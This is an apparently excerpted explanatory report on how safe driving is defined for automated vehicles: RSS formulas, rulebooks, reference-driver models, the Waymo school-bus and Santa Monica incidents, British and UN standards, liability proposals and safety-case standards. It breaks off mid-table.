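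Austin's school district had also reported several cases of Waymos passing stopped school buses since the start of the school year, even though the rule on when to stop for them is among the clearest in traffic law.

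## Safe driving written as rules and formulas

The school bus rule, that traffic must wait while the red signals are on, is clear because drivers can see the signals. Most of the law on safe driving leaves more to judgement, which a programmer has to replace with something a computer can calculate.

### What traffic law leaves open

Legislators wrote traffic law for people, often in words that only people can apply. California, like most US states, forbids following another vehicle "more closely than is reasonable and prudent" but gives no distance. In Arizona, a pedestrian who crosses away from a crosswalk must yield to cars, but drivers must still use "due care" to avoid hitting anyone on the road. Arizona's rules gave Uber's test car the right of way over Elaine Herzberg but did not specify how early it had to brake for her. After a crash, courts decide what due care required, usually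 by asking what a careful driver would have done.

Traffic law also relies on customs that no statute describes. When traffic lights fail in California, drivers must treat the junction as an all-way stop, and they often settle who goes first with glances and small movements. During a power failure in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's robotaxis froze and blocked other cars. Lung and Carlson (2026), in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*, attribute this to the failed traffic lights.

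Sometimes a driver has to break a rule. If a broken-down van blocks the lane beside a solid line, a car that never crosses the line will wait until somebody tows the van away. Many laws make an exception for obstructions, but the programmer then has to define an obstruction. A van being unloaded may be one, but a car waiting at a red light is not, although both are stopped in the lane.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

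The best-known attempt to turn due care into mathematics comes from Mobileye, whose chip classified objects in the Tesla that crashed at Williston. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, first rule out any promise that a car will never be in a crash. A car with traffic on all sides cannot stop the others from hitting it, and it could avoid such situations only by staying parked. They therefore define what a car must do so that it never causes a crash. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), formalises five principles:

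1. Do not hit the vehicle ahead from behind.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Let others give you the right of way; do not take it.
4. Be careful where visibility is limited.
5. Avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another one.

The third principle means, for example, that a green light does not entitle a car to hit a vehicle stuck in the junction.

RSS defines a safe distance along the road and another across it. A situation is dangerous only when both distances are too short. Two cars driving side by side are too close lengthwise, but this doesn't matter while each stays in its lane. If one drifts towards the other, the sideways distance becomes unsafe too, and the drifting car must stop moving sideways. RSS calls the required action the proper response. A road user who doesn't take it is responsible for any resulting crash.

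### The formula for a safe following distance

For a car following another, RSS assumes a bad but plausible case. The car ahead suddenly brakes hard. The car behind accelerates until it responds, and then brakes less hard than the car ahead. The smallest safe gap is

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max)

where

- d is the distance from the front of the rear car to the back of the front car (zero if the result is negative)
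- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear car and the front car
- ρ is the response time of the rear car
- a is the highest acceleration of the rear car during the response time
- b_min is the least braking that the rear car will apply after that
- b_max is the hardest braking that the rear car expects from the front car.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it responds, and the third gives its braking distance. The last term subtracts the distance the front car covers while it stops.

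Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (45 mph). The rear car takes 1 second to respond, accelerates at 2 m/s² during that second, and then brakes at the minimum rate of 4 m/s². The front car brakes at the maximum rate of 8 m/s². The rear car covers 20 + 1 = 21 metres before it responds and reaches 22 metres per second. It then needs 22² / (2 × 4) = 60.5 metres to stop. The front car stops in 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres. The safe distance is therefore 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres.

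That is a gap of 2.8 seconds, longer than the two seconds that many driving instructors teach. The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Safe distance (m) |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5 |
| Response time of 0.5 s | 40.4 |
| Response time of 2 s | 91.0 |
| No acceleration before the response | 45.0 |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 36.3 |
| Front car brakes at up to 10 m/s² | 61.5 |
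| Front car could stop instantly | 81.5 |
| Response time of 0.2 s, and rear car brakes at 8 m/s² or more | 5.1 |

The last row shows what a manufacturer could claim for an automated car with good brakes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that an automated car can use a shorter response time and a higher minimum braking rate than a human driver, and that these values should change on wet or icy roads.

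A proof by induction shows that a car obeying the rule never hits the car ahead. The car starts at a safe distance. If the distance becomes unsafe, the car brakes, and the formula guarantees that it has room either to restore the distance or to stop. It is then safe again, and the same argument applies. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms this part of RSS with KeYmaera X, a program for proving theorems about moving systems.

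The proof holds only if the car ahead never brakes harder than b_max. The Volvo in Tempe could brake at about 9 m/s². If the front car in the example braked that hard, it would stop in 22.2 metres instead of 25, and in the worst case the rear car would hit it at about 11 mph. Preventing all crashes also requires other road users to follow the rules. *Vision Zero* (2019), which adapts RSS to driver assistance, likewise limits its guarantee to cases where "all agents comply with RSS".

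### Who chooses the numbers

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values of parameters such as b_max, the hardest braking expected from the car ahead. A very high b_max protects against almost any braking by that car, but the automated car then leaves gaps so large that it disrupts traffic. A low value lets traffic flow but results in more crashes.

The engineering standard IEEE 2846, published in 2022, lists the assumptions about other road users that a safety model has to include in common situations, such as how hard a vehicle ahead may brake or how long another driver takes to respond. It does not set their values, so in principle one manufacturer could follow the standard with a gap of 5 metres and another with a gap of 91 metres.

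This makes sense because tyres, roads and driving habits differ between countries. Engineers can also fit the values to recorded human driving, and *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model, cites a study that did so. But people often follow too closely, and a model fitted to their driving may also allow gaps that are too short. RSS replaces the word "reasonable" with several numbers, but somebody still has to choose a reasonable value for each.

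### RSS applied to the fatal crashes

With the values of the worked example, a car at 45 mph needs 82 metres to stop for something in its path. Uber's radar detected Herzberg at 107 metres. RSS requires a car to brake for a pedestrian who enters the road at a safe distance, even if the pedestrian doesn't have priority. A car that correctly estimated her path would therefore have had to brake, and it would have had enough room to stop.

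However, the formula uses objects as the software perceives them. Uber's software treated Herzberg as static or as travelling along the next lane, so it did not count her as an obstacle. She was about 29 metres away by the time the software placed her partly in the car's path. Until then, a planner following RSS perfectly would have received the same wrong information and broken no rule.

RSS would at least have ruled out one of Uber's decisions. Uber's software did not brake fully when it could no longer prevent a collision, whereas the proper response in RSS requires a car to keep braking for as long as the situation is dangerous.

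Under RSS, the truck driver would probably have been responsible for the Delray Beach crash. With the example values, the Tesla's stopping distance was 166 metres at 69 mph, and the truck began to cross when the car was less than about 123 metres away. At the speed limit of 55 mph, the stopping distance would have been 114 metres. The fifth principle still required the Tesla to avoid the crash if it could, and hard braking would have been enough. But this duty also depends on detecting the truck, which the Tesla did not do consistently.

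The BlueCruise crashes illustrate a different weakness in RSS. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues discuss a car that swerves at the last moment and exposes a stationary vehicle to the car behind it. In San Antonio, a Chevrolet ahead of the Ford did much the same. RSS does not require the following car to keep enough distance for this case, because it lets that car assume that the car ahead is keeping a safe distance from whatever is in front of it. Once the stationary vehicle comes into view, the following car must brake or swerve, but there may not be room for either.

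Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues justify the assumption by calculating that, without it, a car travelling at 30 m/s that can brake at 10 m/s² would have to stay 45 metres behind the next car. They note that drivers commonly follow much more closely. They acknowledge that such a crash may leave no road user clearly responsible. How much the assumption would have mattered in San Antonio depends on how closely the Ford was following the Chevrolet.

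The fourth principle deals with limited visibility, but its mathematical form does not account for glare, such as the low sun in the fatal crash at Rimrock. It defines an object as visible when nothing blocks the straight line between it and the car. A person standing in glare on an open road is therefore visible, and the rule does not require the car to slow down. Engineers could extend the rule to any area where the cameras cannot detect a person, but the car would then need to detect reliably when its cameras' view is degraded.

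### How the model's authors answer the problem of sensing errors

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use RSS for planning and deal with sensing errors separately, by testing the sensing software on large sets of recordings. Engineers cannot test a planner properly this way, because other drivers would have reacted differently if the car had made a different decision. What the sensors detect depends much less on the car's decisions, so engineers can compare the sensing software's output with recordings in which they know the right answer.

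They also want at least two independent subsystems to be able to detect every object. They claim that with this design, about 100,000 hours of recordings are enough to support a rate of one death in a billion hours of driving. For example, if each subsystem misses a critical object once in 30,000 hours, and the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour about once in 900 million hours. Recordings of 100,000 hours would contain about three failures of each subsystem, enough for a rough check of its failure rate.

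The separation is sensible, because no planner can avoid an object it has no information about, and after a crash, engineers who trust the planner can concentrate on the sensing and the model's assumptions. The claim about independence is much weaker. Suppose one in 100 of the first subsystem's failures comes from a condition that also blinds the second, such as low sun on two sets of cameras. Both then fail together once in three million hours, 300 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Two sensors may also feed the same tracking software, as radar and lidar did in Tempe.

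The multiplication is also valid only if the car responds when either subsystem detects an object, whereas Tesla's emergency braking required both to agree. Such a car also brakes for false alarms from either subsystem, and RSS does not remove this problem.

Small measurement errors can also lead a car to the wrong decision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a car travelling at 30 metres per second with a stopped vehicle 150 metres ahead. The car must start braking at 3 m/s² if the vehicle is in its lane, but can continue if the vehicle is at the roadside. A position error of 5 metres, about 3% of the distance, is enough to mistake one case for the other. To prevent this, they measure an object's sideways position relative to the lane.

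Other researchers have since extended RSS to account for uncertain perception. An extra margin can allow for a position estimate that is a few metres off, but it can't protect a person the software has not detected.

### Ranking the rules

The proofs for RSS require that its rules never contradict each other. A car calculates the proper response to each road user separately and obeys the strictest limit on its acceleration. Wider sets of rules do conflict, as with the solid line and the broken-down van. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a method for such cases, developed at the self-driving company nuTonomy.

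In a rulebook, each rule is a function that gives every possible outcome a score for how badly it breaks the rule, with zero for full compliance. The score for a speed rule can be the number of seconds spent above the limit, so a car with a good reason to exceed the limit does so only briefly. The score for a rule on collisions with people can be the kinetic energy transferred to their bodies, so the car still brakes when it can't avoid an impact.

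The rulebook then ranks the rules. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule that it breaks more badly, there is a higher-ranked rule that it breaks less badly. For example, a car meets an obstacle too late to stop and can either stay in its lane or cross a double solid line into an empty lane:

| Rule, highest rank first | Stay in lane | Cross the line |
|---|---|---|
| Do not collide | 1 | 0 |
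| Do not cross a double solid line | 0 | 1 |

The car crosses the line, because the rule against collisions ranks higher.

If a vehicle is approaching in the other lane, both choices lead to a collision. Censi and colleagues then split the top rule in two, giving avoidance of collisions for which the car would be at fault priority over avoidance of collisions that others cause. The car therefore stays in its lane and hits the obstacle. They say this captures the idea of RSS. Taken literally, however, a strict ranking makes the car accept any collision that is somebody else's fault, however deadly, to avoid even a minor one that would be its own fault. A rule on harm to people, ranked above both, would prevent this.

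A ranking makes such choices visible. Censi and colleagues suggest that national regulations should ideally set the priorities after public debate. Developers can leave two rules unranked where the order doesn't matter.

Engineers can write the rules in temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "until" to ordinary logic. A rule for school buses might read "always, if the car has stopped for a bus with active signals, it stays stopped until the signals are off." A computer can check a planned or recorded drive against this rule. Deontic logic adds obligation and permission, and *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) uses it to restate RSS so that a computer can derive what the rules imply. Both logics remove ambiguity from the wording of a rule, but the car's perception system still has to detect that the signals are active.

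### School buses: a clear rule that proved hard to meet

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that has stopped for students with its red signals on. They may not go on until the bus moves, the signals turn off or the bus driver waves them through. Drivers on the other side of a divided highway don't have to stop. Software that obeys this rule must therefore recognise the bus, its signals, the type of road and possibly the bus driver's wave.

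On 22 September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta approached a stopped school bus from a side street, stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side, near students who were getting off. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October and thought similar incidents had very likely happened before.

Austin's school district then documented 19 violations and asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while students were travelling. Topka, director of NHTSA's defects office, cited the 19 cases in an email and asked Waymo whether it would comply and whether it planned a recall. Waymo refused to suspend its service during those hours, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*.

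Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles on 10 December 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes two conflicting aims. The cars were supposed to stay stopped for a school bus, but they were also designed not to obstruct priority vehicles, which included school buses. A software release of 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. Some cars that had stopped, or were stopping, for a school bus then drove on because the software classed them as obstructing the bus or another priority vehicle.

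A rulebook is meant to resolve this kind of conflict, and Waymo's remedy amounts to a ranking. The updated software no longer prioritises getting out of the way over staying stopped for the bus. Waymo installed it on all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November, before filing the recall. The company linked 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, and reported no collisions.

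The failure was probably rare relative to the number of school buses the cars met. Waymo said in January 2026 that its cars met thousands a week. If they met at least 2,000 a week in the previous autumn, 12 citations in seven weeks is fewer than one per 1,000 encounters. Citations do not capture every violation, so the true rate was probably higher. Even so, a fleet that obeyed the rule in 99.9% of 2,000 weekly encounters would break it twice a week.

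The violations continued after the update, with at least four more in Austin. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reported that by late January Austin had counted 23 in all, and Atlanta had counted nine since May 2025. Waymo says the behaviour appeared only with the August release, so the conflict it described cannot explain any Atlanta violations that happened before then.

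NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) lists two cases, on 12 and 14 January. In the first, the car stopped correctly but drove on after a remote worker wrongly told it that the bus's signals were off. The ranking of rules made no difference in that case, because the car was acting on false information. Waymo had met the school district in December to review data on the buses' light patterns, which suggests that recognising the signals was part of the problem too.

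Waymo argues that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers are, citing more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers recorded in Austin. That total is weak evidence without the number of times each group met a stopped bus. Violations by human drivers are common, but that doesn't excuse violations by a machine whose designers chose its rules in advance.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its evaluation and opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished the update, according to Khaleej Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). NHTSA withheld the total number of incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

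Most of the violations happened after the update, so the update did not end the problem, but it may still have had an effect. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months, much less than the time since then. NHTSA would need the number of encounters in each period to compare the rates. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but part of that time fell in the summer holidays, and a citation requires somebody to record the violation and the police to act on it.

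The NTSB opened its own investigation on 23 January 2026 and expected it to take 12 to 14 months. By December 2026 it had not announced a probable cause, and NHTSA had not announced a result of its recall query.

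## Safe driving defined by a careful human driver

After a crash, a court asks what a careful driver would have done. Regulators and manufacturers can ask the same question before a car goes on sale, and require an automated driving system to do at least as well as that driver. They then need fewer rules, but they need a description of the driver, called a reference driver, that is precise enough to compare the system with.

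### The driver in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car along a highway without constant supervision. A human must take over when the system signals, and normally has at least ten seconds to do so.

The regulation from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts talks on vehicle rules, states some duties directly. For example, the system must be able to stop for a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane at any speed it is allowed to drive. In situations the regulation does not list, the system must perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver".

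An annex offers two models of this driver as guidance. Engineers use a model to simulate how the driver would respond to a dangerous situation. If the simulated driver avoids the collision, the collision counts as preventable, and the automated system should avoid it too. The annex covers three situations: another vehicle cuts in, the vehicle ahead leaves the lane and reveals an obstacle, or the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly.

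When a slower car cuts in, the first model responds in these steps:

1. It ignores the other car's movements until the car's centre is more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane.
2. It takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk.
3. It takes another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and brakes only if a collision is less than 2 seconds away.
4. Its braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²).

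Suppose the automated car is travelling at 30 metres per second and the other car at 20, so the gap closes at 10 metres per second. The other car drifts sideways at 1 metre per second and is 25 metres ahead when it passes the 0.375-metre limit. During the model's delay of 1.15 seconds, the gap shrinks to 13.5 metres. The model then uses 9.5 metres of that gap while its brakes build up and it slows to the other car's speed. It avoids the collision with 4 metres to spare, so the situation is preventable.

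If the gap had been 18 metres, only 6.5 metres would have remained when braking began. The model would have hit the other car at a closing speed of about 15 mph, so the situation would count as unpreventable, as it would for any gap under 21 metres.

The second model predicts whether the two paths will meet, and brakes gently at first if the risk is low. In the example, it starts responding as soon as the other car begins to drift, and brakes about 0.8 seconds before the first model does. It can therefore avoid the collision even with the 18-metre gap.

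The regulation also has a direct duty for cut-ins, with its own formula. The three standards give different answers for the same manoeuvre:

| Standard | Smallest gap at which the collision is avoidable |
|---|---|
| First model | 21 m |
| Direct duty | 19 m |
| Second model | 18 m or less |

(The last two rows assume lanes 3.5 metres wide and ordinary cars that start in the middle of them.)

### How the models compare with real drivers

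Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, compared both models with human drivers. They took 38 near-crashes from a US study that had recorded more than 3,000 volunteers in everyday driving. In each, another vehicle had cut in front of a volunteer, who had braked in time. They reconstructed each scene on a computer, removed the volunteer's braking and let each model respond instead.

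| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Events in which it braked | 34 of 38 | 38 of 38 |
| Typical timing (median) | 0.5 s later than the human | 0.7 s earlier than the human |
| Crashes | 3 | 0 |

With no braking, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash. The first model therefore failed to prevent three of the 24 crashes that ordinary drivers had prevented.

All three involved a car that moved sideways quickly. The first model's response is based only on how far the other car has drifted, and its delay is the same for a slow drift and a sudden swerve, whereas people respond faster when a situation is more urgent. A car moving sideways at 2 metres per second travels 2.3 metres during that delay, enough to put it in front of the automated car before braking begins.

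The second model seems too cautious. In five events it braked more than two seconds before the human did, and in one it responded to a vehicle two lanes away. Too much caution is also a problem in a benchmark, because the model may slow down early for a small movement that a careful driver would ignore, and so avoid a crash from a later swerve that no human could have avoided. The regulation would then require the automated system to avoid that crash too.

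The human drivers' record is perfect partly because the researchers studied near-crashes. However, only three of the 685 events they started from were crashes, so including crashes would probably have changed little. They also left out events in which distraction had contributed. On the other hand, two thirds of the drivers were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues think the group was closer to average drivers than to careful ones. If so, a model of a careful driver should have braked earlier than these people, but the first model braked later.

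### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo's reference driver is called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". Its response time depends on how quickly the situation develops, unlike that of the first UN model.

The company's paper *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) explains how Waymo's researchers fitted the model to people who had their eyes on the road when a conflict arose. They related each response time to the "ramp-up time", roughly how long the scene took to change from normal traffic to an obvious danger, and drew a straight line through the results. With invented numbers, the line might be

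response time = 0.3 s + 0.6 × ramp-up time

The careful human driver used to define safe driving responds after 0.6 seconds when a car swerves into the lane within half a second, and after 2.1 seconds when a car slows gradually over three seconds.

Waymo can make the test stricter by lowering the constant (0.3 in the example), which has much the same effect as choosing a quicker percentile of the population. It sets the value according to the risk it considers acceptable, so the comparison with a human still depends on a number chosen by the company being tested.

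In 2022 Waymo published results from simulations of fatal crashes that had happened around Chandler, Arizona. The simulated car replaced a driver who had to respond to somebody else's mistake.

| | Crashes prevented | Reduction in risk of serious injury |
|---|---|---|
| NIEON | 62.5% | 84% |
| Waymo's software | 75% | 93% |

By this estimate, an attentive driver would have prevented most of these crashes, so the benchmark is much stricter than one based on an average driver. Waymo's software did somewhat better still. But Waymo built the reference driver, chose how strict it should be and ran the simulations. The simulations also covered crashes in which humans had failed, so they provide little evidence about situations that people handle easily and software does not.

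### Santa Monica, January 2026

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo hit a child during morning drop-off near Grant Elementary School in Santa Monica, California. The child had run into the road toward the school from behind a double-parked SUV, and suffered minor injuries.

Waymo said the car braked hard and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit the child. Using its "peer-reviewed model", probably NIEON, the company estimated that a fully attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school*, 2026). A car at 6 mph has less than a fifth of the kinetic energy it has at 14 mph. If Waymo's figures are right, the car's quick response may have spared the child a serious injury.

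The difference in response time behind these figures is small. At a braking rate of 7 m/s², slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes 3.6 metres and slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes 1.3 metres. The modelled human therefore started braking 2.3 metres later than the car did, or 0.3 seconds at 17 mph. (Waymo's statement does not give the human's initial speed, but it refers to "this same situation".)

A lower speed would have achieved more. Suppose Waymo's car responded in 0.2 seconds and the human would have taken 0.5. On those assumptions, the child appeared when the car was 5.1 metres from the point of contact. A human who had already slowed by 5 mph, to 12 mph, would have needed 4.7 metres to respond and stop, and so would have avoided the child despite reacting more slowly.

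A careful driver had reasons to slow down before the child ran out. NHTSA's documents mention other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles already nearby. The agency opened a preliminary investigation into whether the car exercised appropriate caution so close to a school. According to Fox News' *Waymo under federal investigation after child struck*, the agency is also examining whether the car kept to the posted speed limit and how it responded to cues such as the crossing guard. HotHardware's *Waymo Robotaxi Hits Child Near School, Triggering Federal Probe* reports that regulators are asking whether 17 mph was a responsible speed regardless of the limit.

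Waymo's comparison cannot settle this, because its reference driver only reacts. The reference driver starts at the speed the car was already travelling, and its performance is measured from the moment the child appears. Any earlier mistake affects the human and the machine equally, so the comparison does not show it. The second UN model would not help either, since it predicts the paths of road users it can already detect, and the child was hidden.

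Adding anticipation to a reference driver is difficult. Engineers could require it to drive slowly enough to stop for a child who might step out from behind any parked vehicle, but traffic on many city streets would then move at about 12 mph all day. Careful drivers slow down where a child is likely to appear. To imitate them, a model must estimate that likelihood from cues such as a school, the time of day and a crossing guard, and somebody has to decide how much delay a given risk justifies. Measurements of how fast careful drivers pass that school at drop-off time would be a start, but none appear to be public.

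NHTSA does not appear to have announced a result by December 2026. The separate recall query that Claims Journal reported in November concerns school buses.

### The British standard: careful and competent

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also compares machines with a careful human, but the government is describing that human by behaviour instead of reaction times. An automated vehicle may drive itself on British roads only after the transport secretary has authorised it as able to travel safely and legally. In judging safety, the secretary must consider a statement of safety principles. The Act requires the government to write these principles with the aim that automated vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and will make the roads safer overall.

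The careful human driver is already the legal benchmark for judging human driving, according to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*. This driver is better than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone.

The government published a draft of the statement on 17 June 2026, in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026). The third of its ten principles requires vehicles to "predict, detect and respond to hazards proactively", and the fourth requires them to adapt their driving to road and weather conditions. A car that passed a busy school too fast could break the third principle even if it braked perfectly once a child appeared.

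The draft does not give any figures for this. Some people who responded to an earlier consultation wanted a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. The department gave several reasons for rejecting the idea:

- Too few automated vehicles drive in Britain to produce statistically significant results soon.
- Crash risk differs between types of road, and local crash records are not always reliable.
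- Collisions can be counted only after the vehicles are in use, which is too late for a decision on whether to authorise them.

Officials will instead have to judge behaviour. The agency that runs Britain's driving tests has helped to adapt its examiners' assessment framework for automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority defines a careful and competent driver as one good enough to join the training programme for driving examiners. Both approaches can take account of anticipation, but they rely on the judgement that engineers were trying to replace with numbers.

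Some respondents considered the standard too low for machines that never get tired. The department replied that nobody has defined a measurable higher standard, and that stricter requirements would delay vehicles that could save lives. This argument is reasonable if the vehicles meet the lower standard, but that is hard to verify.

The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and the government plans to put the statement before Parliament in 2027, according to the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026). As far as public records show, the ten principles were still a draft in December 2026.

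### The same standard in new UN rules

In June 2026 a UN forum adopted rules for automated driving systems in general, not just for lane keeping. They too require a system to match or exceed a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

The version of the rules for countries that approve vehicles under a 1958 agreement cannot take effect before late January 2027. A formal notice from the United Nations (2026) shows that it was still a draft at the end of July, and that those countries had six months to object. The article's forecast was that the rules would enter into force within about a month.

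These rules describe the human driver even less precisely than Regulation 157 does. Proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, calls the competent and careful driver a "general concept". Each manufacturer would explain how it applies the concept, and the guidance would not favour any approach in advance. One company could then use a driver model that only reacts, while another could also test whether its cars slow down near schools. Whether this produces a consistent standard will depend on how critically the authorities assess the explanations.

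### A duty of care for the computer driver

Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen would apply the human standard in court. Under present US law, someone injured by an automated vehicle may have to bring a product liability claim and prove that the vehicle was defective. Proving a defect can require experts to examine the manufacturer's secret software, which is expensive for an injury as minor as the one in Santa Monica.

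Widen and Koopman (2023), in *Winning the Imitation Game*, propose that the law should treat the automation as a "computer driver" that owes other people the same duty of care as a human driver. The computer driver would be negligent if an attentive, unimpaired person would have driven more carefully in the same circumstances. The injured person could then claim compensation without showing what went wrong in the software. The manufacturer would be liable for the negligence, because a computer has no money to pay compensation.

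This would also preserve the current division of responsibility in the US, where the federal government regulates vehicles and the states regulate drivers. If the law treated an automated driver purely as equipment, questions of fault that states now decide could move to the federal government. *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts* (Koopman, 2023) adds that product liability would still exist, but would no longer be the only remedy for everyday crashes.

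Under this standard, a jury in the Santa Monica case could ask whether a careful person would have driven past the school at 17 mph, so its comparison would not have to start when the child appeared. A jury considering the Tempe crash could ask whether a careful driver would have braked for a woman walking across a lit road, without first establishing why the software changed her classification.

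The proposal has limits. Courts act only after somebody has been hurt, and a verdict about one street does not give engineers a safe speed for another. A human standard can also be too lenient. A car with lidar may detect a pedestrian whom a human driver could not see in the dark. If it hits that pedestrian anyway, it has done no worse than a careful human, even though it was equipped to do better. Regulation 157 acknowledges this problem when it states that an automated system may be able to prevent some collisions that the regulation's models classify as unpreventable.

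### Errors that no careful human makes

A careful driver does not run into the side of a trailer in daylight. At Williston the truck was visible for at least seven seconds. The first UN model, driving at 74 mph, would need 3.6 seconds' worth of distance to respond and stop. Judged by a human standard, an automated driving system that hit the trailer would clearly have failed. (Tesla's Autopilot was driver assistance, so the duty to watch for the truck lay with the human.)

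Finding such errors before a crash is harder. People who choose test scenes for a comparison with humans tend to choose scenes that humans find difficult, such as sudden cut-ins and past fatal crashes. A trailer crossing an open road on a clear afternoon looks too easy to include. Many simulations also give the planning software the correct position of every object, so they test how well the software responds to the trailer but not whether the vehicle would recognise it.

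A driving test has a similar weakness when the candidate is a machine. An examiner who watches a person drive for 40 minutes can assume the person would also notice a trailer, an overturned truck or a child in a costume, because people with normal eyesight recognise such things without special training. Software can drive just as smoothly for 40 minutes and still have a gap in its training data. The British department expects vehicles that behave like careful drivers to be collectively as safe as careful drivers, but an inference that is well founded for people needs separate evidence when applied to machines.

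Driverless cars have already made some errors of this kind. In late 2025 a Waymo in San Francisco killed KitKat, a well-known neighbourhood cat. Video showed that the cat had been under the stationary car for several seconds while a woman crouched beside the car and tried to coax the cat out. Critics said that a human driver would have noticed that something was wrong. A person crouching next to a car is reason enough to wait, even if the driver can't see the cat.

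Averages can conceal such errors. Suppose human drivers would kill 100 people over some distance and automated cars would kill 60, 20 of them in crashes that any attentive person would have avoided. The automated cars would save 40 lives overall, but a human who caused those 20 deaths would be considered negligent. Koopman and Widen argue that a lower total is therefore not enough. They want automated vehicles to meet several criteria, including avoiding negligent driving and not shifting risk onto vulnerable people.

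Keeping such cars off the road until they stop making these errors would lead to 40 more deaths over that distance. This is a serious objection to a ban, but much less so to a duty of care. A company could keep operating cars that reduce deaths overall while compensating the victims of the 20 negligent crashes, which would give it a financial reason to fix the cause. Regulators would still have to decide how many such crashes to tolerate before ordering the cars off the road.

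## Safety cases: arguing that a vehicle is safe before it drives

A smooth test drive is weak evidence that software will recognise a trailer or a person pushing a bicycle, so a developer needs other evidence before the vehicle carries passengers. Engineers present that evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Railway and defence engineers wrote safety cases long before carmakers did.

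### The parts of a safety case

A safety case consists of claims, context, evidence and arguments. A claim is a true or false statement, such as "the car can stop from 45 mph within 30 metres". The context limits the claim, perhaps to dry roads and tyres with a legal tread. The evidence might be a set of track tests. The argument explains why that evidence is enough. For example, the engineers may have tested the heaviest version of the car on its most worn tyres.

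A claim about a whole vehicle is too broad to test directly, so engineers divide it into smaller claims until each one rests on evidence. They usually draw the result in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which Tim Kelly introduced at the University of York. Claims, called goals, appear in rectangles. A parallelogram holds a strategy, the reasoning that connects a goal to its sub-goals. Circles hold evidence, and rounded boxes hold context. A small diamond marks a goal that nobody has supported yet.

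*A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) describes the diagram as a directed acyclic graph. Its arrows never form a loop, so no claim can support itself, even through a chain of other claims. The notation makes an argument easier to follow, but *A Methodology for Automating Assurance Case Generation* (2020) points out that a clear diagram does not improve the argument it shows.

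### Three standards for three questions

Three standards shape most safety cases for automated vehicles. Each deals with a different question.

| Standard | Question for the engineers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | What if a part fails? | A broken wire cuts the power to the radar |
| ISO 21448 | What if everything works and the car is still unsafe? | A working camera cannot make out a person in low sun |
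| UL 4600 | Is the whole argument complete, and is it still true? | The company expands to a snowy city and nobody revises the argument |

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions. Its methods suit brakes and steering, where engineers can list the ways a part may break and add a backup. The Tempe crash fell outside its main scope because no sensor or computer in Uber's car had broken.

ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies, in which a system does what its designers intended but what they intended was not good enough. A car can comply fully with ISO 26262 and still have this problem.

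UL 4600, an American standard, gives criteria for judging whether a safety case is acceptable, according to *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025). It does not prescribe a sensor, a test or a number of miles. Assessors use it to find what a company has left out of its safety case.

A newer document, ISO/PAS 8800, adds guidance for components that use AI. Nolte and colleagues object that it assumes engineers have already analysed the safety of the whole car, and gives no method for connecting that analysis to the component's performance. For example, a developer may know that a detector finds 98% of pedestrians in test pictures but have no way to calculate how often the car will hit a pedestrian.

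### Known and unknown hazards

ISO 21448 divides all the situations a car may meet into four areas.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A person on a crosswalk in daylight, whom the car handles well | Low sun on a road with pedestrians |
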